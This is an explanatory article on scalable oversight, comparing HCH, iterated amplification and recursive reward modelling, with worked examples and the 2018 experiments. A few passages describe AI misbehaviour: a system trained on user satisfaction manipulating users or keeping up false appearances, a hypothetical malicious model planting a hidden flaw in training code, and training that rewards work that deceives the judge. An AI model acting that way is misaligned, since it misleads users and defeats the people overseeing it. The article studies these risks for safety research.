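# Recursive reward modelling, iterated amplification and HCH: how they differ and what they share

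## Supervising work that people cannot do or check

HCH, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are three linked proposals for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot do or assess. They date from 2016 to 2018 and belong to a field now called scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) defines the field's question as whether an overseer with limited means can evaluate and steer a more capable system using far fewer resources.

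A machine learning model improves only when it has some signal of what good performance is. For most useful tasks, that signal comes from people, who either demonstrate the task or judge attempts at it. If they can do neither reliably, the training signal will be unreliable too.

### Demonstrations, rewards and comparisons

In supervised learning, a model receives inputs paired with the outputs it should give, such as photographs with labels or questions with answers. Training adjusts the model until its own outputs are close to those in the pairs. When the paired outputs record what a skilled person did, the model learns to imitate that person.

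Imitation requires someone who can demonstrate the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's, which a person would struggle to steer through the movements it should learn.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration. The model acts and receives a number, the reward, for how well things went, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The model that produces the behaviour is called the policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a function that maps everything the agent has done and observed so far to a probability for each possible next action. Nobody has to know which action was right at any given moment, because the learning algorithm traces a good or bad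 outcome back to the earlier actions that caused it.

In reinforcement learning, a game's score can serve as the reward, but most work has no score, and no person could rate every attempt that training requires. Instead, a second model, called a reward model, learns from a limited number of human judgements to predict how good an outcome is, and the policy trains against its predictions. In the 2017 experiments, people watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A neural network fitted to their answers supplied the reward, and people compared new clips as the policy improved. A simulated robot learned to do one backflip after another from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the researchers' time. The researchers could recognise a backflip, though it was unclear how anyone would write a reward function for one.

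Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people compare more consistently than they score. To turn comparisons into scores they used a standard statistical formula, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(a) for the score that the reward model gives to outcome a. Then

P(a preferred to b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b))

If a has a score of 2 and b has a score of 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers a to b is exp 2 / (exp 2 + exp 1), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between two scores matters, so a reward of this kind has no natural zero.

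Training then compares the prediction with the person's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. It is about 0.31 if the person picked a, and about 1.31 if they picked b. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over many comparisons, and a choice that the model rated as unlikely shifts them more than one it rated as likely.

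The fitted scores are reliable only near the cases that people have judged. When the 2017 team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. Collecting new judgements during training fixed the problem. This works only if people can see what is wrong with the behaviour, which is easy in Pong.

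### Where the signal runs out

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts training problems by the form of learning and the source of the training signal. This gives a table of six boxes, each with an example.

| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
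| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

An algorithmic signal is one that a program can compute, such as the winner of a game of Go. A human signal comes from a person, such as someone who labels an image or judges driving. In the last column, neither signal is available. A single person cannot perform the task or take in enough of the situation to judge how a machine performed it. When the paper appeared, most machine learning fell into the boxes for image classification and game playing. Reinforcement learning from human judgement was only beginning, and there seemed to be no general method for the last column.

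The middle of the bottom row has since filled up. Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as an established part of how developers finish a language model, alongside a newer kind of training in which the reward comes from verifying answers. The right-hand column remains, and more work now falls into it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) observes that developers train current systems for autonomous software engineering and new mathematical research, and that as such tasks become broader and more complex, it gets harder to find an automatic reward that covers everything relevant. Many of these tasks also have goals too fuzzy for a program to check, so a person still has to check the work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may also work faster than anyone can review.

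The transit system is an example from the last column. Suppose a city wants a model that can say which of two designs is better. Developers could train it to imitate human verdicts, but those may be far from the best available. They could instead train it on how transit systems turn out in the long run, but they would wait ten years for each new data point. According to Christiano and colleagues, developers in practice tend to settle for a short-term measure that correlates with what they want. Optimising hard for that measure then weakens the correlation, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Their example is user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and a fair proxy for long-term benefit until a system trained to maximise it learns to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The lack of a good training signal is therefore a safety problem as well as a limit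 on what machines can learn to do.

People may be unable to do or check a task for different reasons. Leike and colleagues list outcomes that are very technical (machine code), very complex (a corporate network), very high-dimensional (the internal activations of a neural network) or slow to show their effects (a new gene in an existing ecosystem). More expertise or patience would help with the machine code, but much less with the gene, because even experts have to guess at its effects.

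### Why judging may be easier than doing

Learning from judgements can go further than imitation only if people can recognise good work that they could not have produced. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many of the tasks that matter, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, whether ease is measured by labour or by the number of insights required.

The usual argument that evaluating a solution is easier than producing one is about search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that whoever produces a solution has to find it among a vast number of possibilities, whereas whoever evaluates it has one candidate to look at. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check. Complexity theory has a more precise version, such as the problem of finding a round trip that visits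 every point in a network exactly once. With known methods, the search can take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, while checking a proposed trip is quick. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems (the conjecture that P differs from NP), though nobody has proved it. Anyone who can check solutions can also, in principle, find one by trying candidates until one passes, so the checker's only advantage is avoiding the time that search would take.

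The evidence outside mathematics is less rigorous. In the essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike cites peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes upwards of 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That is a real signal for very little effort, but the judges may share blind spots, and two committees that each reject most papers would agree fairly often by chance. Leike concludes only that the principle seems to hold at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

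One clear exception is a yes-or-no question, such as whether 8,633 is prime. To check the bare answer "no", a person has to look for factors, which is the same work as answering the question. Leike and colleagues concede this but reply that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation. Here the explanation is 89 × 97, which a person can check with one multiplication. Some true answers have no explanation this short, and the reply is weaker for them.

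Judging can also be harder than producing when a task has many acceptable answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to a dartboard, which gets easier to hit as it gets bigger, though its exact edge may stay difficult to draw. A producer needs only one answer well inside the edge, but a judge may have to rule on answers right along it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) adds that checking takes little effort only once somebody has written the standard to check against, and writing that standard is itself production. In the transit system example, the standard is most of what the city lacks.

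The most relevant exception for supervising AI is work built to deceive the judge. Leike's essay gives a hypothetical example in which a malicious system writes training code and secretly controls the source of randomness to plant a hidden flaw in the resulting model. A reviewer who does not know the trick will pass the code. If the code is too risky to run before review, rewriting it from scratch might be less work than finding the flaw. Even without malice, ordinary training mildly encourages deceptive work because it rewards a policy for whatever the judge approves, even if it is unsound.

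Checking work may be easier than doing it and still be too hard. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike imagines a language model that writes an entire code base. People already overlook subtle bugs in one another's programs, and they would overlook them here too. But if a second model flags a line as containing a bug, checking whether it does takes much less effort than finding the bug unaided. The help is only partial, because confirming one bug does not show that the rest of the code is clean. All three proposals build on this general kind of help, in which a person works with machine assistance instead of alone.

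### Three proposals

Paul Christiano described HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", in January 2016. HCH is the answer a person would give if they could ask questions of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they also had the machine.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (Christiano et al., October 2018) sets out iterated amplification. The method repeatedly trains a model on the output of a person assisted by copies of that model.

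Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, followed with recursive reward modelling in November 2018. The method trains a model on a reward learned from the judgements of a person assisted by models trained earlier in the same way.

HCH is a definition, whereas iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are training procedures. HCH specifies an answer, as one might specify the last digit of an enormous number, without offering a way to obtain it. Developers can run the training procedures and get an actual model, good or bad.

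Recent papers tend to mention the procedures together. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes both as ways to break hard evaluation problems into simpler ones that people can supervise and put back together. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* groups them with debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, because each method uses AI to strengthen the signal from human judgement. These broad descriptions leave open how HCH, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling differ in what they split into parts, in the signal a model learns from and in what the training tends towards. They also leave open whether the three share a core that would make it fair to call them versions of a single scheme.

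## HCH: a person who consults copies of themselves

The answer to a hard question usually depends on the answers to many others. In the post *Implementing our considered judgment*, Paul Christiano gives the example of how long a flight takes, which depends on the weather, the crew and the congestion at the destination. The competence of the crew depends in turn on each of its members. Christiano therefore defined his considered judgement about a question as what he would say after working on it for a few days with his ordinary tools and an oracle. The oracle answers any further question with his considered judgement about it.

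Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a repost of his 2016 definition, calls the person Hugh and replaces the oracle with a machine. The machine answers each question as Hugh would if he also had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

### The definition as a recursion

Write H(Q; M) for the answer that a person H gives to question Q when they can put questions to a machine M. Then

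HCH(Q) = H(Q; HCH)

HCH appears on both sides, so this is a condition that HCH has to meet, and it does not say where to start. A depth limit supplies a starting point:

HCH₀(Q) = H(Q), the person alone

HCHₙ(Q) = H(Q; HCHₙ₋₁)

HCH₁ is a person whose helpers work alone. HCH₂ is a person whose helpers each have helpers who work alone. For any finite n, every chain of questions in HCHₙ ends with someone who answers without help. HCH without a limit gives the answers that HCHₙ converges to as n grows, if they converge.

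Readers of Christiano's post asked how the recursion could ever stop. Whether it does depends on how Hugh uses the machine, and one reader, Vaniver, pointed out that some strategies fail. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the result is an infinite chain of Hughs who do no work. Answers can come back to him if each Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the others into smaller ones.

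The definition also has to say how long each person may think. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth treats this as a second setting alongside the choice of person, and notes that time has to stop for anyone waiting for a helper. Otherwise, as *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* observes, the whole tree would have only as long as the person at the top. The taxonomy is by Ought, an organisation that has run experiments on splitting up thinking. In its version, each person has 15 minutes, and the limit applies to the total number of people consulted instead of the depth. Each person receives a budget and decides how much of it a subquestion may use. Removing the limit on the number of people gives HCH.

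### Pineapples in Denmark

Leike and colleagues illustrate this kind of reasoning with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. Nobody is likely to know, but a person can make a rough estimate from the population, how many pineapples each Dane eats and how long a pineapple spends in storage. Each of these becomes a question for a helper, who may split it again. The figures and the two questions about households in the tree below are illustrative guesses.

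- How many pineapples are there in Denmark? *6 million × 0.5 × 2/52, or about 115,000*
  - What is the population of Denmark? *About 6 million*
  - How many pineapples does the average Dane eat in a year? *1 ÷ 2 = 0.5*
    - How many pineapples does a household buy in a year? *About 1*
    - How many people live in a household? *About 2*
  - How long does a pineapple stay in storage? *About 2 weeks*

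Six copies of one person produce this answer, and the tree has two levels below the top, so it is a case of HCH₂. The person at the top reasons that 3 million pineapples pass through the country each year and that each stays for 2/52 of a year. The copy who estimates household size does not need to know that the question is about fruit.

The number of people in the tree grows quickly as it gets deeper. If everyone asks three subquestions and there are four levels below the top, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 people. With b subquestions each and n levels below the top, the number is (bⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1).

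Nobody in the tree is cleverer than Hugh, so any gain has to come from the amount of thinking and how the copies organise it. A reader posting as cousin_it asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. That comes to 1,111,111,111 days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that it was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader objected that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. They disagree about whether hard problems can be split at all, which is an empirical question.

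### Weak and strong HCH

In the original definition, a helper receives a question, returns an answer and can't be consulted again. Suppose the helper asked about storage had tins in mind and answered "two years", so the estimate rose to 6 million. The person at the top could ask a new helper whether two years sounds right, but could not ask the first one what they had meant.

Christiano later described a stronger version of HCH in which the person can have an extended conversation with a helper. As Ought explains it, each reply from a helper comes with a pointer, a label for the helper's state just after replying. The person can use the pointer to ask a follow-up question or pass it to another helper, who can then continue the conversation. Because earlier states remain available, the person can also return to an earlier pointer and ask something different.

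Pointers can also stand for data. A person with 15 minutes cannot read a list of a million items, so in the original version nobody could give them one to sort. With a pointer, they can pass the whole list to a helper without reading it, or open only the part they need. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses this difference to distinguish weak HCH, where people exchange plain text, from strong HCH, where the text can contain pointers to any amount of further text.

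*Epistemology of HCH* notes that the original version is now called weak HCH, but many writers use "HCH" for either version. Both can branch into a tree, and strong HCH adds the dialogue and the pointers. The shared name has led some readers to think that weak HCH is a chain in which each person passes a single question to the next, and that only strong HCH can branch. Christiano's phrasing, in which Hugh consults a copy who consults a copy, may have encouraged this, but his definition sets no limit on how many questions Hugh may ask. His reply about general relativity also accepts a "branching factor" of ten and mentions pointers separately, as a way to strengthen the model.

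### Thinking in parts, with no training

HCH divides the reasoning behind an answer among copies of one person. Each copy does part of it and returns the result to whoever asked. There is no model to train, so there is no supervision signal, and nobody scores answers or chooses between two attempts. The copies learn from one another's work only through the answers they receive, so a copy does not get better at a type of question because other copies have answered it before.

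To build an actual system, developers would need something to stand in for the copies. Christiano sketches several options, including one that uses a prediction algorithm P. He defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ, which differs from P's prediction of HCH. To learn to predict HCH directly, P would need examples of what HCH says, and none exist. For HCHᴾ, P can learn from the answers a real person writes after consulting the current predictor. However, P's mistakes enter at every level, and Christiano expects HCHᴾ to be less accurate than P's direct prediction of HCH. What such systems converge to depends on how developers train them.

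### Three ways to read the idea

Nobody can run HCH, so it is unclear what would count as a good or bad result for it. *Epistemology of HCH* distinguishes three uses of the idea, each judged by its own standard.

HCH can serve as a definition of considered judgement. We have no examples of perfectly considered judgement to compare it with, so we can only test whether it matches people's intuitions about the concept. Two such intuitions are that a considered judgement should take in many perspectives and that it should not change without new information. An argument that Joe Collman first made about debate suggests that HCH may conflict with a third, because most people would expect a considered answer to address the question asked. A person who wants to do the most good might decide that a cure for some cancer matters far more than the question in front of them, and answer with the cure.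 If Hugh is such a person, HCH may also ignore the question, though doing so might be admirable.

Other researchers treat HCH as an intermediate alignment scheme, between an ideal and a design. *Epistemology of HCH* compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that defines what someone truly wants as what they would want if they knew all the facts, had time to consider every option and could catch their own biases. That proposal describes a target but doesn't explain how to build a system that meets it, whereas HCH has a structure of questions and helpers that developers can try to approximate. On this reading, researchers assume that HCH would be aligned and ask whether a practical system can come close to it. Ought's experiments with human participants fit this approach. A poor result would be evidence against HCH's capability, but little evidence about whether its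 answers would be safe.

Theorists can also treat HCH as a model of computation, comparable to a Turing machine. Nobody can formally specify a person, so theorists replace the person with something they can specify, such as any algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of its input, and then prove which problems the tree could solve. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* reports such results, including that strong HCH can solve a larger class of problems than weak HCH. The proofs assume that everyone in the tree follows the chosen strategy perfectly, so they cannot show whether a tree of real people would be wise.

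### Would it be safe?

Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely, but also said it had plenty of problems. *Humans consulting HCH*, a version of the post on the explanatory website Arbital, describes HCH as "a pretty problematic model".

One problem is that a harmful message could spread through the whole tree. The reader cousin_it imagined a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same text as their own answer. If HCH returned this text to every question, each Hugh who consulted the machine would read it and repeat it, so the machine would still be imitating Hugh perfectly. The condition HCH(Q) = H(Q; HCH) holds for this outcome just as it does for a sensible one. Christiano agreed that if lines of questions can go on forever, choosing the person does not settle what HCH is, and that ruling out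 bad solutions takes further work.

A depth limit solves part of this problem. The people at the bottom have no machine to brainwash them, so their answers are fixed, and so are the answers of everyone above them. But somebody in a finite tree could still write a brainwashing text, perhaps by accident while looking for a convincing argument, and it would then pass upwards from reader to reader. For messages that a person cannot safely read, Christiano proposes meta-execution, which Ought describes. A tree of people carries out the step that one person would have performed, and they receive the message in pieces hidden behind pointers, so no individual needs to read all of it. Ought claims only that this may prevent the damage. If the people in the tree collectively work out what the message means, they may also be persuaded by it.

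Another doubt is that ordinary mistakes could add up. If 121 people each have an independent 99% chance of doing their part correctly, the chance that all of them do is only about 30%. Ought points out that an error by the person at the top spoils the whole answer, and that an error lower down can do the same unless those who use the result are careful. Copies of one person also share the same false beliefs and blind spots, so a second copy given the same question is likely to repeat the mistake. The whole can fail even if every step looks reasonable to the person who takes it, because nobody sees all of the work. Ought suggests letting people inspect a record of the entire tree, but they would have to do that in small pieces too, which may be as hard as the original problem.

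Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, an exchange about building capable systems out of weaker ones. He argued that a system can behave badly even if each of its parts is harmless. Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is safe because its parts are. He thinks misalignment comes specifically from pressures within a system that optimise for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such pressures, combine them without introducing any, and repeat.

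That reply addresses the fear that the tree might acquire aims of its own. It does much less about bad judgement, since a tree of well-meaning people who share a false belief can go wrong even without such aims. Here Christiano relies on the choice of person, hoping for good results when the human is "suitably prudent and wise". He acknowledges that prudence has a drawback. A Hugh who distrusts long, persuasive arguments is safer from the universal answer, but he will also reject some sound ones.

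Even a wise Hugh might fall short if some reasoning works but no number of people could understand it. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to state what would rule this out. He calls a question-answering system "ascription universal" if, roughly, it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. A system without this property could be asked to oversee a computation that has relevant information the system cannot find out. Christiano believes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has this property.

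## Iterated amplification: learning from an assisted person's answers

Nobody can build the machine that HCH requires, so iterated amplification starts with an untrained model in its place. A person answers questions with help from copies of the model, the model trains on those answers, and the improved model then helps the person answer harder questions. Christiano and colleagues also use the name for a wider family of methods, but the algorithm they ran in 2018 uses imitation to train a model to answer questions.

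According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the person must be able to break a task into clearly smaller components and to do very small instances of it alone. For example, a person can split the defence of a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. Splitting these further eventually leads to small questions, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

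### How the training works

Call the person H and the model X. The assisted person, written Amplify(X), is H working with several copies of X. Given a question Q, H thinks of a subquestion Q₁ that would help, and a copy of X returns an answer A₁. H reads it and chooses the next subquestion, which can depend on A₁. After a fixed number of subquestions, k, H writes a final answer A. The researchers save the whole exchange as a transcript:

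(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

X could train on H's final answers alone, but a neural network may need millions of examples, and no person could write that many. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H′, to predict the subquestions and final answer that H writes in each transcript. H′ need not predict the subanswers, because X supplies those. Learning how H splits questions and combines answers should take much less data than learning the whole task.

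Training then consists of four processes:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the researchers record the transcripts.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts to predict H's moves.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help, which produces pairs of a question and an answer, (Q, A).
4. X trains on these pairs to produce A from Q in one go.

Combining H or H′ with copies of X is the amplification step, because the combination can answer questions that X alone cannot. Training X on the combination's answers is the distillation step, which turns a slow system that calls a model many times into a single fast model.

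### The fifth power of a permutation

One of the 2018 tasks concerns permutations. A permutation s sends each element of a set to an element of the same set, and no two elements go to the same place. Here is one with six elements:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s(x) | 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The fifth power s⁵(1) is the element reached by starting at 1 and applying s five times. To find it, H halves the power and adds one extra application of s if the power is odd:

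s^(2k)(x) = s^k(s^k(x))

s^(2k+1)(x) = s(s^k(s^k(x)))

Since 5 = 2 × 2 + 1, this gives

s⁵(1) = s(s²(s²(1)))

H works from the inside outwards:

1. H asks X for s²(1), and X answers 5.
2. H asks X for s²(5), and X answers 6.
3. H looks up s(6) in the table, which is 3.
4. H answers 3.

The resulting training pair is the question "What is s⁵(1)?" with the answer 3, and X receives the table of s alongside the question. The pair leaves out the intermediate answers, 5 and 6, so X must learn to get from the table to 3 without them. H′ instead learns from the steps, which follow a short routine: halve the power, put the first answer into the second question, and finish with a look-up if the power is odd. The same routine works for every permutation, and H′ never sees the whole table.

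Christiano and colleagues call a look-up like the one in step 3 a primitive question, and H receives the correct answer to it from the data. Primitive questions get the process started because H can use them without help from X. H can find s²(1) with two look-ups, so squares and cubes are the first useful answers for X to copy. Once X can produce those, H can use them to find powers from four to seven, then powers up to 15, and so on.

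The accuracy of the pair depends on X's subanswers. If X had answered that s²(1) is 2, H would have asked for s²(2), received 3, looked up s(3) and answered 1. X would then have trained on a wrong answer, and the procedure would not have detected the error.

### Why the four processes run at once

In principle, training could go level by level, as Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) explain in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* by comparison with a recursive algorithm. They sort tasks into levels of difficulty, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. People supply answers to the tasks in T₀ and demonstrate how to split a harder task into tasks one level down. The model solves T₁ tasks by splitting them, trains on its own solutions until it can solve T₁ tasks directly, and moves on to T₂. They add that in practice these stages would overlap.

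The researchers keep collecting transcripts and updating H′ as X improves, partly because H′ has to predict how H reacts to X's answers, and those answers change. At the start of training, X's output is random, so H mostly receives nonsense. A version of H′ trained only on those early transcripts would have few examples of how H combines good subanswers.

The training pairs also go out of date, because each pair reflects what X could do when it was made. In the 2018 experiments, X trained on each pair about ten times before the program removed it. X is always learning to match an assisted person who is slightly better than X alone. As X improves, the assisted person has better helpers and improves too.

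A model that learns from its own output can become unstable. Christiano and colleagues generated new pairs using a running average of X over about 1,000 batches of training, rather than its latest version. Early experiments suggested that this steadied the process, and it did not noticeably slow learning.

Some questions do not fit neatly into levels. One example from the 2018 tasks is finding the shortest path between two points in a network. To find the first step from x towards y, H first asks X the same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever seems closer to y. In HCH this could go on forever, but here X ends the chain by answering immediately, however badly, and each pass can improve the answer a little.

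The collaboration does not have to be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one copy, X still has something to learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, so a task that is hard to do in parallel causes no special difficulty.

This kind of training has a precedent in AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves, a search uses the network to look ahead and find better ones, and the network trains on the results of the search. In iterated amplification, H plays the role of the search and X the role of the network. But the rules of a game determine who won, and iterated amplification has no such outside standard. In the transit system example, H might ask copies of X to compare how useful the two designs are, what they cost and what could go wrong. To combine the answers, H has to decide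 which risks are acceptable and how much a benefit is worth. X learns these value judgements from H's answers along with the skill, even if the judgements are poor.

### Five puzzles and no people

The first experiments used a hand-written program instead of a person as H in five puzzles, and the researchers counted how often they had to consult it. OpenAI explained that a human would have introduced complications, and planned to involve people later.

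| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of a permutation? | Halve k | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of earlier ones? | Find the values of the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
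| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of the values of all strings that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

The puzzles grew during training. A permutation, for example, had eight elements at first and 64 by the end. The program raised the difficulty whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from H′ and X, so X could pass this test with wrong answers.

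For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained X separately by supervised learning on the correct answers. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than supervised learning. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, whereas iterated amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H. Iterated amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because producing each pair took three to ten calls to both X and H′. The researchers generated the pairs on a second machine in parallel, so training took the same time overall.

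The method reduces the work H has to do. X still trained on an enormous number of question-answer pairs, but H′ and X generated them. OpenAI described the aim as matching supervised learning with less information, not surpassing it, and on these tasks the method matched it. The result also showed that training can avoid collapse even when the targets keep changing and there are no correct final answers to train on.

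The researchers chose puzzles with known solutions to measure success. The method is meant for tasks without known solutions, and the experiment provides much less evidence about those. A program's ability to split permutation puzzles perfectly is no evidence that people can split a question about economic policy, or that a model could learn to imitate their less tidy splits. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect realistic tasks to need far more examples of splitting and perhaps a high-quality language model as H′.

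The researchers also had an easier job choosing training questions than a designer of a realistic system would. X can help only if it has practised the kinds of subquestion that H asks, including ones that nobody would ask for their own sake. The researchers first chose one of five ranges (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 or 32–63) and then a power k within it, so squares and cubes came up about a fifth of the time. If they had chosen k evenly between 2 and 63, squares and cubes would have come up only 2 times in 62, though all the harder answers depend on them. Nobody has such a list of ranges for questions about transit systems.

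Another simplification Evans and colleagues point to is that each puzzle splits into smaller puzzles of the same kind, and Christiano's team trained a fresh model for each. A transit question, by contrast, splits into questions about construction costs, passengers and the landscape, and one model would have to answer them all. In 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no other paper that had implemented the method, and of no published research that applied it to natural-language tasks.

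X also learned only by copying in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications X would instead maximise a reward learned from the assisted person.

### Adding depth one level at a time

H asks X subquestions, and X answers them without asking any of its own. Every answer in the training data therefore involves only one level of splitting, however hard the question is, and the depth comes from repeating the process.

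To see how, suppose that training proceeds in separate rounds and that X copies perfectly. In the first round X is useless, so H answers alone, and the trained model X₁ gives the answers that H gives alone. In the second round H has help from X₁, and X₂ learns the results. In the notation used for HCH,

X₁(Q) = H(Q) = HCH₀(Q)

X₂(Q) = H(Q; X₁) = HCH₁(Q)

Xₙ₊₁(Q) = H(Q; Xₙ) = HCHₙ(Q)

Each round adds one level to the tree that X imitates, but nobody runs the full tree. Finding s³²(1) with a full tree would take 31 copies of H: one at the top, two working on sixteenth powers, four on eighth powers, eight on fourth powers and 16 on squares. In iterated amplification, one H answers the same question with two calls to X. A similar tree with 20 levels would need more than a million copies of H, but X could imitate it after 20 rounds if it copied perfectly in each one. Evans and colleagues regard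 not having to run the full tree as a key property of the method, since the number of calls in the tree can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

The shape of the tree depends on what H may do. If H could ask only one subquestion each time, X would approximate a chain of people instead of a branching tree. No finite amount of training reaches the version of HCH that has no depth limit. A comment under Christiano's post on HCH defines a series of learned predictors, each trained to predict the one before it, and notes that reaching the limit of the series would take infinitely many training steps. The real algorithm does not train in separate rounds, because its four processes run at once. At any moment X may be good at shallow questions, fair at deeper ones and useless at the deepest.

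After training, the researchers discard the splitting procedure and keep X, which may have learned a quite different method. In the six-element permutation above, all the elements lie on a single loop, so five steps forwards lead to the same place as one step back. A network could therefore find that s⁵(1) = 3 by looking for the element that s sends to 1. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because, although people can often divide an interesting problem into easier parts, solving the parts independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

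With that freedom, X may also agree with the tree on familiar questions but differ from it on others. Evans and colleagues expect distillation errors to be larger on inputs unlike those in training. Anyone who doubts an answer can run H′ with X again and inspect the subanswers, though these also come from X.

### How errors grow

Mistakes can spread upwards as they do in HCH, but here X also learns the spoiled answers and passes them on as subanswers to harder questions. A simple model gives a sense of how quickly this could get worse. Suppose that each question needs two subanswers, that both must be right, that errors are independent and that nobody corrects any of them. Write aₙ for the accuracy after n levels of splitting. Then

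aₙ = (aₙ₋₁)², so aₙ = a₀^(2ⁿ)

If X answers the simplest questions with 99% accuracy, the accuracy after five levels is 0.99³², or about 72%.

| Levels of splitting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from 99% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 72.5% |
| Starting from 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 96.8% |

The calculation assumes that X copies the assisted person's answers perfectly. If copying makes another 1% of the correct answers wrong at each level, accuracy after five levels falls to about 53%.

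Christiano and colleagues measured much smaller losses on the permutation task. They compared X with the combination of H′ and X at each depth, up to powers between 32 and 63. The combination was slightly less accurate at a given depth than X was at the depth below, because it needed several correct subanswers from X. X was always less accurate than the combination it was learning to imitate. The simple model includes both kinds of loss, but here they stayed small enough for the method to work.

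When the lower levels are nearly perfect, the formula predicts only a small loss per level. Squaring 99.9%, for example, gives about 99.8%. On permutations, the combination's accuracy on squares and cubes quickly approached 100%, because H′ could look up those answers. X also kept training on shallow questions while it learned deeper ones, so its early mistakes could be corrected. By the formula, 99% accuracy after five levels requires about 99.97% at the bottom. That is plausible for a puzzle with exact answers, but much less so for a question such as whether a city's residents would accept a new bus route, where even careful people disagree.

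H can also catch some errors, which isn't possible in the simple model. In the 2018 tasks, H returns a question mark when the subanswers are inconsistent or inconclusive. In the shortest-path task, for example, H asks X for the first point on the path from x to y, then checks whether that point is next to x. If it isn't, H returns a question mark. This check is easy because adjacency is a primitive question, but most subanswers about a transit system can't be checked this way.

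Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by repeating a computation. If three independent copies are each wrong 1% of the time, at least two are wrong at once only about 0.03% of the time, so a majority vote removes most errors. But copies of X, like copies of one person, tend to make the same mistakes. Voting also requires matching answers, and three sensible answers to an open-ended question may all differ.

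Some losses come from distillation itself. Evans and colleagues use the example of multiplying large numbers. A person can work out 384 × 19 by splitting it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and then splitting those products further. A small, simple neural network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in a single call, even from correct answers, and learning from its own answers is generally harder. No network avoids this problem entirely, because a single call cannot in general reproduce the work of an exponentially large tree. AlphaZero's network did not learn perfect play either, though it became very strong by human standards.

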